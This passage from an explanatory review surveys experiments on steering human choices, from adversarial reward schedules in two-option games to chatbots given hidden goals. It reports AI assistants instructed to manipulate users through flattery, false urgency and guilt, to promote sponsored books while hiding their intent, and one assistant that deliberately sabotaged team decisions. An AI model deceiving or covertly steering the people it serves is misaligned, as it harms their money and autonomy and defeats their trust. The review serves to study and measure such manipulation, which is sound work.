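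The new players chose the target on 70% of trials. Dezfouli and colleagues compared this with the 50% one might expect from equal numbers of rewards, but they had no control group for this game. The adversary had done better in simulation, where it got the learner model to choose the target on 76.4% of trials. The researchers suggest that the people who supplied the training data may have differed from those who faced the adversary.

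Another possible reason is that the learner model was trained only on ordinary play. An adversary pushes players into situations that rarely arise otherwise, and a model's predictions may be poor there. The same concern applies to Centaur. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to limit this problem. They also propose collecting data from people who have faced the adversary, retraining the learner model on it and repeating the process. A company whose users come back every day could easily do the same.

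### How to waste 25 rewards

A reward on the square the player doesn't choose counts towards the 25, but she never finds out about it. The adversary can therefore use up the other square's rewards when she is unlikely to pick that square. Suppose the learner model gives a 90% chance that she will choose the target next. She then has only a 10% chance of finding a reward placed on the other square. If the adversary could place all 25 rewards on trials like this, she would find two or three of them on average, and would reasonably conclude that the other square hardly ever has a reward.

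Dezfouli and colleagues simulated further games to see how the adversary creates such moments. In one, it began by rewarding the target on every trial. Once the simulated player had settled there, the adversary used up the other square's rewards unnoticed. It also rewarded the target only some of the time, which barely affected the player's choices and saved rewards for later. Whenever the player switched to the other square, the adversary rewarded the target more often for a few trials, until the player came back.

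Another simulated player tended to alternate between the squares. After trying the non-target square and winning nothing, it usually returned to the target on the next trial. The adversary put a reward on the non-target square for that trial, so the player usually missed it.

A player can fall for this without reasoning badly. She favours the square that has rewarded her more often, which would be sensible if the rewards didn't depend on her own choices. She is like a judge who takes every report at face value because she doesn't know how the prosecutor chose the investigation.

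### Errors and misplaced trust

The second game tests whether people can hold back a response. On each of 350 trials, the player sees a shape and should press the space bar for one kind, such as an orange circle, but not for another, such as a blue triangle. Nine trials in ten call for a press, so pressing becomes a habit. The adversary controls only the order of the shapes, which it chooses to cause as many errors as possible. It is open-loop, so it can't react to an individual player's mistakes.

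People made 11.7 errors on average when the adversary set the order and 9.5 when the order was random. That is 23% more, but only about two extra errors in 350 trials. In the random version, people made more mistakes on the rare shapes as the game went on, and the adversary placed more of these shapes towards the end. It didn't place them all there, presumably because players can stay alert for a short burst.

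In the third game, the player is an investor and the adversary is her trustee. In each of ten rounds she receives 20 units, worth a cent each, and hands over as many as she likes. The researchers triple what she hands over, and the trustee returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. If she hands over all 20, the trustee receives 60, so she gains 10 units if it returns half and loses 5 if it returns a quarter.

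To train the learner model, Dezfouli and colleagues had 232 people play with a trustee that repaid at random. These people generally invested more after a generous repayment. The researchers then trained one adversary to earn as much as it could, and had it play with 209 people. It repaid generously in the early rounds, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% to encourage a larger investment. It earned significantly more than the random trustee had.

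They trained another adversary to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. If the investor handed over 10 of their 20 units, it might return about a third of the 30 it received, leaving each player with 20 for the round. In games with 155 people, it ended with a smaller gap in earnings than either the random trustee or the selfish adversary. It did this partly by building trust early on, because when the investor hands over very little, no repayment can make the two players' earnings equal for that round.

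The selfish adversary was given no description of trust, yet it learned to use early payouts to attract larger deposits, as swindlers do. This suggests that the method could find weaknesses its designers haven't thought of. But Dezfouli and colleagues didn't compare the adversary with human trustees who were trying to earn as much as possible, so we can't tell whether it exploits trust better than a person would.

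### An adversary built for the wrong player

An adversary's success depends on how closely its simulated players resemble the real ones. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary for the two-square game against Q-learning, a standard formula that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. The tactics that worked on the formula were quite different. A few early rewards on the target square were enough to keep the formula choosing it, as long as the other square gave none. The adversary left most of the rewards for later, when it rewarded the target often enough to offset the rewards on the other square.

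When the researchers swapped the two adversaries in simulation, most of the effect disappeared. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) had already reported a similar result. It tested reward schedules designed for Q-learning and for CATIE, a different model of how people choose, on simulated players that followed Q-learning.

| Study | Type of schedule | Designed for | Tested on | Share of choices going to the target |
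|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues | Adaptive | Q-learning | Q-learning | 73.4% |
| Dezfouli and colleagues | Adaptive | Q-learning | Learner model of people | 58.1% |
| Dezfouli and colleagues | Adaptive | Learner model of people | Learner model of people | 76.4% |
| Dezfouli and colleagues | Adaptive | Learner model of people | Q-learning | 55.2% |
| Dan and Loewenstein | Fixed in advance | Q-learning | Q-learning | 64% |
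| Dan and Loewenstein | Fixed in advance | CATIE | Q-learning | 53% |
| Dan and Loewenstein | Adaptive | Q-learning | Q-learning | 70% |
| Dan and Loewenstein | Adaptive | CATIE | Q-learning | 52% |

Reward schedules designed around the wrong model of the learner can influence choices less than a schedule designed without a model. When Dan and Loewenstein put all the target's rewards at the start and all the other option's rewards at the end, Q-learning chose the target 55% of the time, slightly more than under the schedules designed for CATIE.

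These results count against the argument from self-control. The adversary trained on Q-learning pursued its goal just as consistently as the one trained on people, but it would have had little influence over people because it had learned about a different kind of player.

### Models against intuition

Dan and Loewenstein published their simulations to launch the Choice Engineering Competition, which invited researchers to design reward schedules for the same 100-trial game. They wanted to know whether quantitative models of choice, which predict how much each reward will change behaviour, could steer people better than qualitative principles such as the importance of first impressions. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place 25 rewards on each option over 100 trials, too many to test on people, but a designer with a good model can search for the best ones on a computer.

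Teams could enter a static track, in which they fixed the whole reward schedule in advance, or a dynamic track, in which they submitted a program that set each trial's rewards based on the player's earlier choices. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people, assigning more of them to the entries that were doing well.

The published conclusions seem to contradict each other. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, conclude that quantitative models shaped behaviour most successfully. The Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the best schedule was based on CATIE, a model that combines several tendencies, such as following trends, repeating earlier choices and exploring. That schedule did significantly better than those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. But Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem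 (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that an algorithm based on one psychological idea beat every other entry.

*Behind RaCaS*, the winning team's account, traces the idea to colleagues who tried the team's early schedules and kept saying they had worked out the logic. The team suspected that people like finding a pattern and will stay with an option to see whether it continues. They named their algorithm RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick".

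During the first 11 trials, RaCaS rewarded every second choice of the target. It then moved to every third choice, every fourth and, from trial 41, every fifth, before shortening the intervals again towards the end. If the player chose the other option, RaCaS paused the pattern until she returned to the target. After ten choices of the target without a reward, RaCaS switched to an easier pattern.

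RaCaS also hid the other option's rewards by placing them on trials when the pattern gave the target a reward too. The better a player understood the pattern, the more likely she was to choose the target on those trials and miss them. RaCaS left any remaining rewards for the final trials, when many players had stopped checking the other option.

The team entered two slightly different versions, which led players to choose the target 70.4% and 69.2% of the time, or 69.8% overall. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues think better-tuned versions could raise that share, since they chose some details arbitrarily.

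RaCaS players won about 25 rewards on average, the same as they could expect from choosing at random. But players who chose the target 40 to 60% of the time won 28, compared with 24.6 for the rest. The steering therefore seems to have cost a typical player a few cents that she could have won by exploring more.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that people value regularity for its own sake. That may be true, but RaCaS also hid rewards, so players won less often when they tried the other option. A player who cared only about winning and never noticed a pattern would have had some reason to prefer the target too. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare RaCaS with a version that hides rewards just as well but places rewards on the target at irregular intervals. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues call for experiments that vary the degree of regularity, and they acknowledge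 that a feeling of control or a dislike of uncertainty could explain the result.

### Why both sides could claim to have won

The two conclusions probably concern different tracks. The organisers judged static and dynamic entries separately. The CATIE schedule appears to have won the static track, while RaCaS won the dynamic one. One version of RaCaS beat the best static entry by 3 to 8 percentage points and the other by 2 to 7 (95% intervals), which puts that entry at about 65%.

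Much of this lead could come from adapting to the player, which a static schedule can't do. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, replacing the static schedule for Q-learning with a dynamic one raised the target's share from 64% to 70%, with no change in the theory of how the player chooses. That six-point gain is about as large as RaCaS's lead, so the lead isn't evidence that the team's psychological idea was better than CATIE. RaCaS also beat the other dynamic entries, but a competition tests only what teams submit, which may not be the best that either approach could produce.

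A schedule designed by intuition also came close to winning the static track. The RaCaS team's static schedules put the target's rewards early, and the other option's rewards either at the end or where players were unlikely to find them, on the assumption that people rarely switch straight after a win. The better of these schedules reached roughly 64%, which was not significantly different from the winner. The Hebrew University's claim that CATIE did significantly better than intuition may be true of the intuitive entries as a group, but it doesn't seem true of the best one.

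Models and intuition are not fully separate here, because CATIE's equations express human ideas about psychology and RaCaS is a program with exact rules. Unlike the adversary, neither learned by itself how to steer people.

RaCaS's 69.8% is almost identical to the trained adversary's 70%, but the players were in separate studies rather than randomly assigned to the two programs. Dezfouli and colleagues had also modified the competition's software and rewritten its introduction. The similar results therefore don't establish that a machine and a few researchers are equally good at this task.

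Chance alone could also hide a real difference. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' results imply that RaCaS players' shares had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If the adversary's players varied as much, even a randomised comparison of 262 and 157 people would have a margin of error of more than 3 points either way. Besides, the adversary had learned from the records of 484 players, while the RaCaS team had tested their ideas on themselves and their colleagues. The trained adversary's clearer advantage is that Dezfouli and colleagues could reuse their method for other games, whereas it isn't obvious how RaCaS would play as a trustee.

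*Learning to Lie* (2025), a small experiment, compares a theory with a learned model more directly. An AI assistant worked normally with teams of people for ten rounds, then tried to damage their decisions in the next 15. It planned its attacks with a cognitive model for 12 teams and with a machine-learned model of how people behave for 13 others. Average scores in both groups fell below the level projected from the first ten rounds, but the drop was statistically significant only with the learned model. Attacks planned with the learned model also did significantly more damage than those planned with the cognitive model. This favours learning from data, but the experiment involved very few teams and tested only one theory, and another theory might have done better.

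### Checking for steering

People may not notice that rewards are steering them, so an auditor would have to look for signs in their behaviour. George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this in *Attractor Inversion*. They fitted a recurrent network to choices in the two-option game and the response-inhibition game. The network had only four hidden units, few enough for researchers to see how it works.

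If a player picks the same option again and again and never wins, her preference in the network shifts after each loss until it reaches a fixed point, where further losses don't change it. In the two-option game, George and colleagues found that this point was −0.24 without an adversary and 1.11 with one. If these figures are the log-odds of choosing that option, they correspond to choosing it 44% and 75% of the time. A player under the adversary's influence would then still favour an option that kept losing, while players without an adversary would slightly prefer the alternative. George and colleagues conclude that adversaries change how players respond to wins and losses in general, not just their individual choices.

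In their proposed audit, an auditor would fit the network to each user's records, calculate this fixed point and flag anyone whose value had moved outside the normal range. The auditor would need the company's records and data from users nobody had tried to steer, who may be hard to find if every user of a service faces the same kind of algorithm. A shift wouldn't prove manipulation, because ordinary experience can also cause one, as when someone who has come to love a good restaurant forgives a few bad meals.

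George and colleagues also report that a player's fixed point before any manipulation predicts her susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36% of players who resisted were almost indifferent between the options at the start. This measure could help an auditor identify people at risk or a company choose its targets. Heidhues and Koszegi found that such targeting makes exploitation more attractive.

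The correlation may not show that a player's starting value predicts how easy they are to steer, though. If susceptibility means the change from that starting value, players who happened to start unusually low would tend to rise and those who happened to start unusually high would tend to fall, which would produce a negative correlation on its own.

### Rules that people vote on

Machines can also set rewards in a way that people can reject. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and co-authors had groups play an investment game. The players received unequal amounts of money and decided how much to put into a shared fund that benefited everyone. A rule then determined how much each player got back.

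The researchers used simulated players based on human data, much as Dezfouli and colleagues had done, to train an AI system to design a rule that would win votes. Real people then played under the system's rule and under human-designed rules, and voted on which they preferred. The system's rule, which reduced the initial inequality and penalised players who contributed little, won a majority.

This system also learned to influence people by controlling their rewards, but it could succeed only if they preferred what it gave them after trying the alternative, a choice the players in the two-square game did not have. Voting is an imperfect safeguard because people can judge only the effects they notice, and a majority can vote for a rule that treats a minority badly.

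### From one-cent clicks to real decisions

RaCaS moved choices 20 percentage points away from an even split, compared with 1.4 points for the average government nudge, but its players had little reason to resist. They received 40 cents for taking part and a cent for each reward, so being steered cost them very little. If each reward had been worth €10, more of them might have kept checking the other option, but the experiments don't show how many.

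The players also had no reason to care about either option before the game began. A newspaper subscriber usually knows whether she reads the paper, and a schedule of small rewards would have to overcome that knowledge. Having only two options also makes players easier to steer. A player who gives up on one square has to choose the other, but with ten squares she could choose any of the other nine.

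Above all, the program controlled everything the players learned about their options. Hiding rewards works only because players never see whether the other option would have given a reward. If the game had shown both results after every choice, players could have counted 25 rewards for each option. In most markets, people can read reviews, ask friends or try a competitor. A gambling app is closer to the experiment, because it controls when each user wins and what each user sees.

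But even users of a gambling app can delete it. These games ended after a set number of trials, so they can't show whether people would still be choosing the target after a month or would have quit.

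## Experiments with assistants that have a hidden goal

In the reward games, a program steered people by controlling what they won. A shopping or banking chatbot usually controls only what it says, and its users can ask questions and argue back. To test how far words alone can steer people, researchers have built AI advisers instructed to push a particular option without telling the user. Randomised experiments compare these hidden-goal assistants with honest assistants, a page of text or no help.

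### Steering shoppers and savers

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to imagine needing advice. About half imagined needing it on purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and the rest on emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario came with four options, only one of which suited the imagined user. The three bad purchases were a product that might not exist, one over the user's budget and one with a low initial price followed by subscription fees. The three bad responses to an emotional problem were avoiding it, venting and blaming oneself.

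People rated the options, discussed them with an assistant for at least ten turns and then rated them again. All the assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers told a neutral assistant to act in the user's interest. They gave a second assistant a hidden goal of earning points, with 100 for getting the user to prefer one particular bad option, 50 for another bad option and none for the best. A third had the same goal and a list of 11 manipulation tactics, including flattery, false urgency and guilt trips.

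Sabour and colleagues counted a harmful shift whenever someone moved from the best option to a bad one, or from one bad option to another.

| Decision | Change after the conversation | Neutral assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Harmful shift | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchase | Shift towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problem | Harmful shift | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
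| Emotional problem | Shift towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Harmful shifts were about twice as frequent for purchases, and just over three times as frequent for emotional problems, when the assistant had a hidden goal. The odds (the number of decisions with a harmful shift for each decision without one) were about four times as high for purchases and about five times as high for emotional problems. Neither calculation supports the claim that harmful choices became five to eight times as likely. The only ratio in the table that large is for shifts towards the best purchase, which were six to seven times as frequent with the neutral assistant. The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases, 62.3% with the hidden goal and 35.8% without it, which imply a smaller effect.

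Part of the gap comes from good advice that people with a hidden-goal assistant missed. The study can't show how people would have chosen alone, because everyone in it had an assistant. A larger study of savings plans can show this, according to idw's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), a press release about research at the University of Bayreuth. The study's 3,700 participants chose between two providers of the same fictional index fund. Each provider was cheaper on one of two fees, but one was always cheaper overall for the amount a person had decided to save. Participants earned more if they chose well.

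Without advice, 64% of participants chose the better provider. This rose to 87% when an AI chatbot recommended the better provider and fell to 34% when it recommended the worse one. Biased advice therefore lowered the share by 30 percentage points, somewhat more than the 23 points by which good advice raised it. Comparing only the two kinds of advice would have shown a 53-point gap, making the harm look almost twice as large.

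In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a real book from a catalogue of about 5,500 and expected to receive it. A randomly chosen fifth of the books on display were secretly "sponsored", so readers who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

Some readers used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, the researchers asked the readers whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each reader's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The detection score in the table is the average across readers.

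| How readers chose | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade readers to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade readers and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

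The first two rows don't differ significantly, so talking to a chatbot instead of searching had little effect by itself. The second and third rows used the same interface, so the difference between them shows the effect of the instruction to persuade. That instruction moved about a third of readers to a sponsored book, and the five models did not differ significantly.

Readers could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, since readers would otherwise have given up the books they had been talked into. But most readers in every group took the dollar, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. They evidently didn't care much about the book they had chosen, which probably made them easier to steer.

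### Money, politics and health

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran a much larger test of the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. In the finance task, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the policy task, they considered a real proposal, such as ending tax breaks for private schools in the UK. In the health task, they compared two invented supplements.

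One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the proposal, and instructions not to deceive anyone. For a second group, the researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. A third group had no AI and read cards that argued for one side. The experiment therefore measures how much more a conversation achieves than one-sided text.

People gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. They could then stake some of their bonus, worth a few dollars at most, on their chosen investments, donate it to a campaign group or spend it on a trial of the supplement. The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who initially opposed the side that the model or the cards supported.

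| Topic | Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and orders to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance | Staked bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy | Changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy | Donated bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health | Changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health | Spent bonus money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model changed opinions more than it changed what people did with their money. In the policy task, it raised the share of people who changed sides by about 15 percentage points, but the small increase in donations could easily be due to chance. It also raised the share who agreed to sign a petition from 34% to 39%. In the finance task, both AI groups were significantly more willing to stake their bonus, but they were betting on their final mix of funds, so the increase may partly reflect greater confidence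 after a long discussion.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have helped people understand the technical details of the funds. If so, part of the large effect in finance came from learning. Their measure of efficacy counts everyone who moved in the intended direction, whether a good argument or a manipulative one persuaded them.

The weak results in health may be due as much to the cards as to the model. The health cards looked like reviews from other users, and they changed more minds than the cards in the other tasks. People also found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on supplements, possibly because its safety training made it cautious. The same model could have looked more or less manipulative if it had been compared with different cards.

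Results also varied by country. People in India differed significantly from people in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, which covered the four main outcomes in each of the three tasks. For example, they were more likely to make commitments in the policy and health tasks, although their existing opinions were less likely to become stronger. Americans were more likely than Britons to donate to a campaign. But these comparisons combine people who talked to the model with those who read cards, so they show that people in some countries were readier to change their minds or commit money, not that the added effect of talking to the model, compared with reading cards, was larger there.

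### Whether psychological tactics add anything

The list of tactics made no visible difference in Sabour and colleagues' experiment. For purchases, harmful shifts were 1.8 percentage points less frequent with the list than without it. But these groups had only 38 people each, and each person made three decisions. Even if we treat those decisions as independent, the 95% interval for the effect of the list runs from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of about 11. The list could therefore have had a moderate effect that the study was too small to detect.

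Akbulut and colleagues' groups were large enough to give a clearer answer. The model told to manipulate did significantly better than the model with only a hidden goal on three of the 12 outcomes. It was more likely to strengthen people's existing opinions in both finance and health, and more likely to change their opinions in health. It had no significant advantage on any of the six measures of what people did or agreed to do.

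Ordering the model to manipulate people made it do so more often, but did not make it measurably more persuasive. The researchers had another language model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulation, such as appeals to fear or guilt. At least one kind was detected in 30.3% of replies when the model had orders to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions did about equally well at changing opinions, and almost exactly the same share of people donated.

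Some of these techniques may backfire. People were less likely to change their minds in the model's favour in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to do so when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt because a person was already resisting.

The 30.3% and 8.8% figures are also uncertain. The language model that checked the conversations was about 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on harder ones. It checked only the policy conversations, so its results don't show whether manipulative replies explain the advantage in health. People rated the health assistant with orders to manipulate as more knowledgeable than the other version (3.3 out of 5 compared with 2.8), so it may have had the advantage simply because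 it was better to talk to.

In the book experiment, the models chose their own tactics. They almost always praised sponsored books more warmly, and usually matched them to the reader's tastes. Outright fabrication was rare. The tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats about the other books and giving them flat, perfunctory descriptions. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. A bookseller could use these tactics without having studied psychology.

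When Salvi and colleagues told the models to hide their intent, the models toned these tactics down, and the share of readers choosing sponsored books fell by about 20 percentage points. In the researchers' statistical analysis, the change in tactics accounted for a little over half of the fall. So how an assistant presents the options matters, but telling a capable model which psychological tactics to use seems to add little, because it already finds effective ones when it has a goal.

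These experiments do not show that knowledge of psychology is useless to an AI system, because all the models had presumably learned about flattery, framing and false urgency from their training data. Even without a list of tactics, Sabour and colleagues' hidden-goal assistant had the results of each user's personality test and instructions to consider the weaknesses associated with that personality. To measure what such knowledge contributes, researchers would have to prevent an assistant from using it, for example by comparing a hidden-goal assistant that can speak freely with one that can only name the option it recommends.

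Sabour and colleagues tested whether any of 27 personal and situational factors made people more susceptible. One was significantly related to shifts in purchases and one to shifts in emotional decisions, which is about as many as chance alone would produce. These results give a company little help in choosing its targets, though a study with so few people could have missed real differences.

The role of trust is also partly a guess, because none of these studies randomly varied how much people trusted their assistant. The savings-plan experiment provides the best indirect evidence. People followed the chatbot both when it was right and when it was wrong, which suggests that many relied on its recommendation without working out the fees themselves. An adviser can easily mislead someone who relies on it in this way, without any special understanding of that person's biases.

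### Whether people notice

Most people don't notice that an assistant is steering them, but the share who do depends on how researchers ask. Sabour and colleagues counted people who mentioned signs of influence, without being asked directly, when describing their overall impressions. Among those discussing purchases, 13% mentioned such signs after talking to the assistant with a hidden goal and 29% after talking to the one that also had tactics. Among those discussing emotional problems, 8% and 10% did. Large majorities called both assistants helpful.

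Salvi and colleagues asked readers directly whether they noticed any bias. Only 22.3% did when a chatbot was openly trying to persuade them, and 14.6% did when it had instructions to hide its intent. Readers who noticed the steering could usually identify the promoted books, so the low detection scores mostly come from readers who suspected nothing. In the DeepMind study, people in the finance and policy tasks rated the model between 3.5 and 3.7 out of 5 for being balanced and objective, even though it had instructions to argue for one side.

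The subtle chatbot, which hid its intent, was harder to detect but sold sponsored books to 41% of readers, compared with 61% for the less subtle version. A company that cares only about this month's sales would prefer the less subtle version, since most readers don't notice that one's intent either. A company worried about its reputation might accept fewer sales to reduce the risk of getting caught.

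Warnings and labels had surprisingly little effect. When Salvi and colleagues warned readers beforehand and put a "Sponsored" label on every promoted book, 55.5% still chose one, 5.7 percentage points fewer than in the unlabelled version. That fall was not statistically significant, and the standard errors imply that the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. They also ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so readers weren't randomly assigned between the two.

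Even among readers who saw the labels, the detection score was only 35.1%. Some may have reported no bias because they didn't regard disclosed advertising as bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers knew which books were sponsored but didn't connect this with how the chatbot talked about them. Readers also couldn't tell from a label that the chatbot had given every other book a dull description.

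The labelled chatbot is a difficult case for the hidden-influence account of manipulation. The labels disclosed its sponsorship, so on that account it was arguably just persuading people, yet it was almost as effective as the unlabelled version. But the labels didn't explain how the chatbot was influencing readers, and if readers need to know that as well as what it is promoting, its influence was still hidden.

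The savings-plan study also tested disclosure. One version of its chatbot was openly a bank's AI, and participants knew the bank could profit from their choice. According to idw, this did not measurably reduce the chatbot's influence. Financial knowledge didn't give much protection either. People who chose to save larger amounts tended to know more about finance, and more than 87% of them picked the better provider without advice, but fewer than half did after misleading advice from an AI.

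After Salvi and colleagues explained the experiment and revealed which books were sponsored, they again offered readers the choice between the book and $1. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, and by 1.2 points in the search group. Only about a third had kept their book the first time, so a fall of 5 points means that roughly one in seven of those readers changed their minds.

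### Stakes, conversations and goals

Participants in Sabour and colleagues' study played users whose needs the researchers had written, and chose between products without brand names, but didn't buy anything. Someone spending her own money on a fitness tracker would have more reason to check the reviews. The other studies involved small real rewards, and people may be more careful when choosing a pension.

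People can be influenced even when real money is at stake. In a laboratory experiment described by ProMarket, 265 people had €15 to spend on clothing from Amazon and could keep whatever they didn't spend. Those who shopped with conversational AI tended to spend more than those who used ordinary search, but didn't get better products. Some of the AI users had a version of ChatGPT instructed to recommend expensive items, while others used the ordinary ChatGPT or Google's Gemini.

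People also had few ways to check what the assistants told them. The funds and supplements in the DeepMind study didn't exist, and participants couldn't leave the browser window. Salvi and colleagues asked readers not to look books up online. As in the reward games, these restrictions gave the assistants far more control over what people knew than they would have in an open market. In the DeepMind study, the model had less effect on opinions about real policies, which people may already have read about, than on opinions about invented funds.

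Each study also covered a single session, and the book experiment took readers about 11 minutes. Longer contact could make an assistant more influential, because it would learn more about its users and could earn their trust with good advice before giving bad advice. The selfish trustee in the investment game used a similar strategy. But longer contact would also give people time to discover that the fitness tracker never arrived or that the subscription cost more than they expected. A study that ends when someone makes a choice can't show which effect is stronger.

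Finally, the researchers wrote the goals themselves, so the experiments show what an assistant can do for a company that wants to steer its customers, not how often assistants would try to steer people without such instructions. Akbulut and colleagues provide some evidence on this from conversations between Gemini and simulated users. When Gemini's only instruction was to help the user decide, 1.9% of its replies contained manipulation. This rose to 22.3% with a hidden goal and 64.5% with orders to manipulate. The last two figures are more than double those from conversations with real people, so the simulated users evidently drew out more manipulation than real ones do.

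A model that behaves well without a hidden goal could still acquire one through training, for example if developers reward it for replies that users like and it learns to flatter them. Outsiders can also plant misleading material in the documents an assistant consults. *The Illusion of Choice* tested assistants that had both tampered documents and instructions to present the evidence misleadingly. These assistants reduced the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points, compared with up to 28 points for AI agents deciding on people's behalf. Because the experiment combined both methods, it doesn't show how much an outsider could achieve by tampering with documents alone.

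## Experiments that pit AI against human persuaders

The experiments with hidden goals compared one assistant with another, or with a page of text, so they don't show whether a company would sell more with a chatbot or with a good salesperson. Other researchers have tested this by giving AI systems and people the same persuasion task.

### Champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against unusually strong human persuaders. Participants recruited online rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, which showed how much ratings changed without persuasion.

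The AI persuaders were general-purpose models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to argue from information. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals they could argue best, and everyone else had to use the same ones. The professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations for various causes. In every group except the ordinary people, the top four persuaders won prizes of £250 to £1,000.

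| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | £12 an hour | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | £24 an hour, plus about £8 per conversation depending on results | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, plus about £8.50 per conversation depending on results; 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
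| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI moved opinions by about 13 points. In the main analysis, none of the 275 individual persuaders matched its average. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

Forty-three of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching. They could see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any stage. Their persuasive effect rose by about 1 point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

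When the researchers held the AI to roughly human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Without those limits, it had written 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 and took 95 seconds. The tie may still slightly overstate the AI's ability, because its conversations averaged 6.4 exchanges and the debaters' averaged 4.7. The rules also slowed the humans, who couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A salesperson with ready-made answers would lose less time.

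### From opinions to donations

Donations are more relevant than changes in ratings on a scale to the choices that sellers care about, because people who donate give up money they could have kept.

An AI's effect on people's opinions is a poor guide to its effect on such choices. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models promoted eight real petitions to people in the UK. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect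 on opinions and the effect on signing was almost zero (0.05).

An AI that beat debaters at changing opinions therefore wouldn't necessarily beat people at changing behaviour, and the contest with the canvassers included a separate test of donations. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to one of 18 canvassers or to Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, just over three times as much. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more.

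Google DeepMind's experiment found hardly any effect of AI on donations, but it compared the AI with cards that argued for the same side, which are much harder to outperform than an unrelated chat. The choice of comparison doesn't explain Claude's lead over the canvassers, because both faced the same one. However, the canvassers' experience came largely from talking to people rather than typing. It is also easier to give away a pound received a few minutes earlier than to take on a monthly subscription.

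### Paid to answer correctly

A quiz makes it easier to see whether persuasion helps or harms people, because each answer is either right or wrong. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money when the quiz taker chose the promoted answer. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. Quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful.

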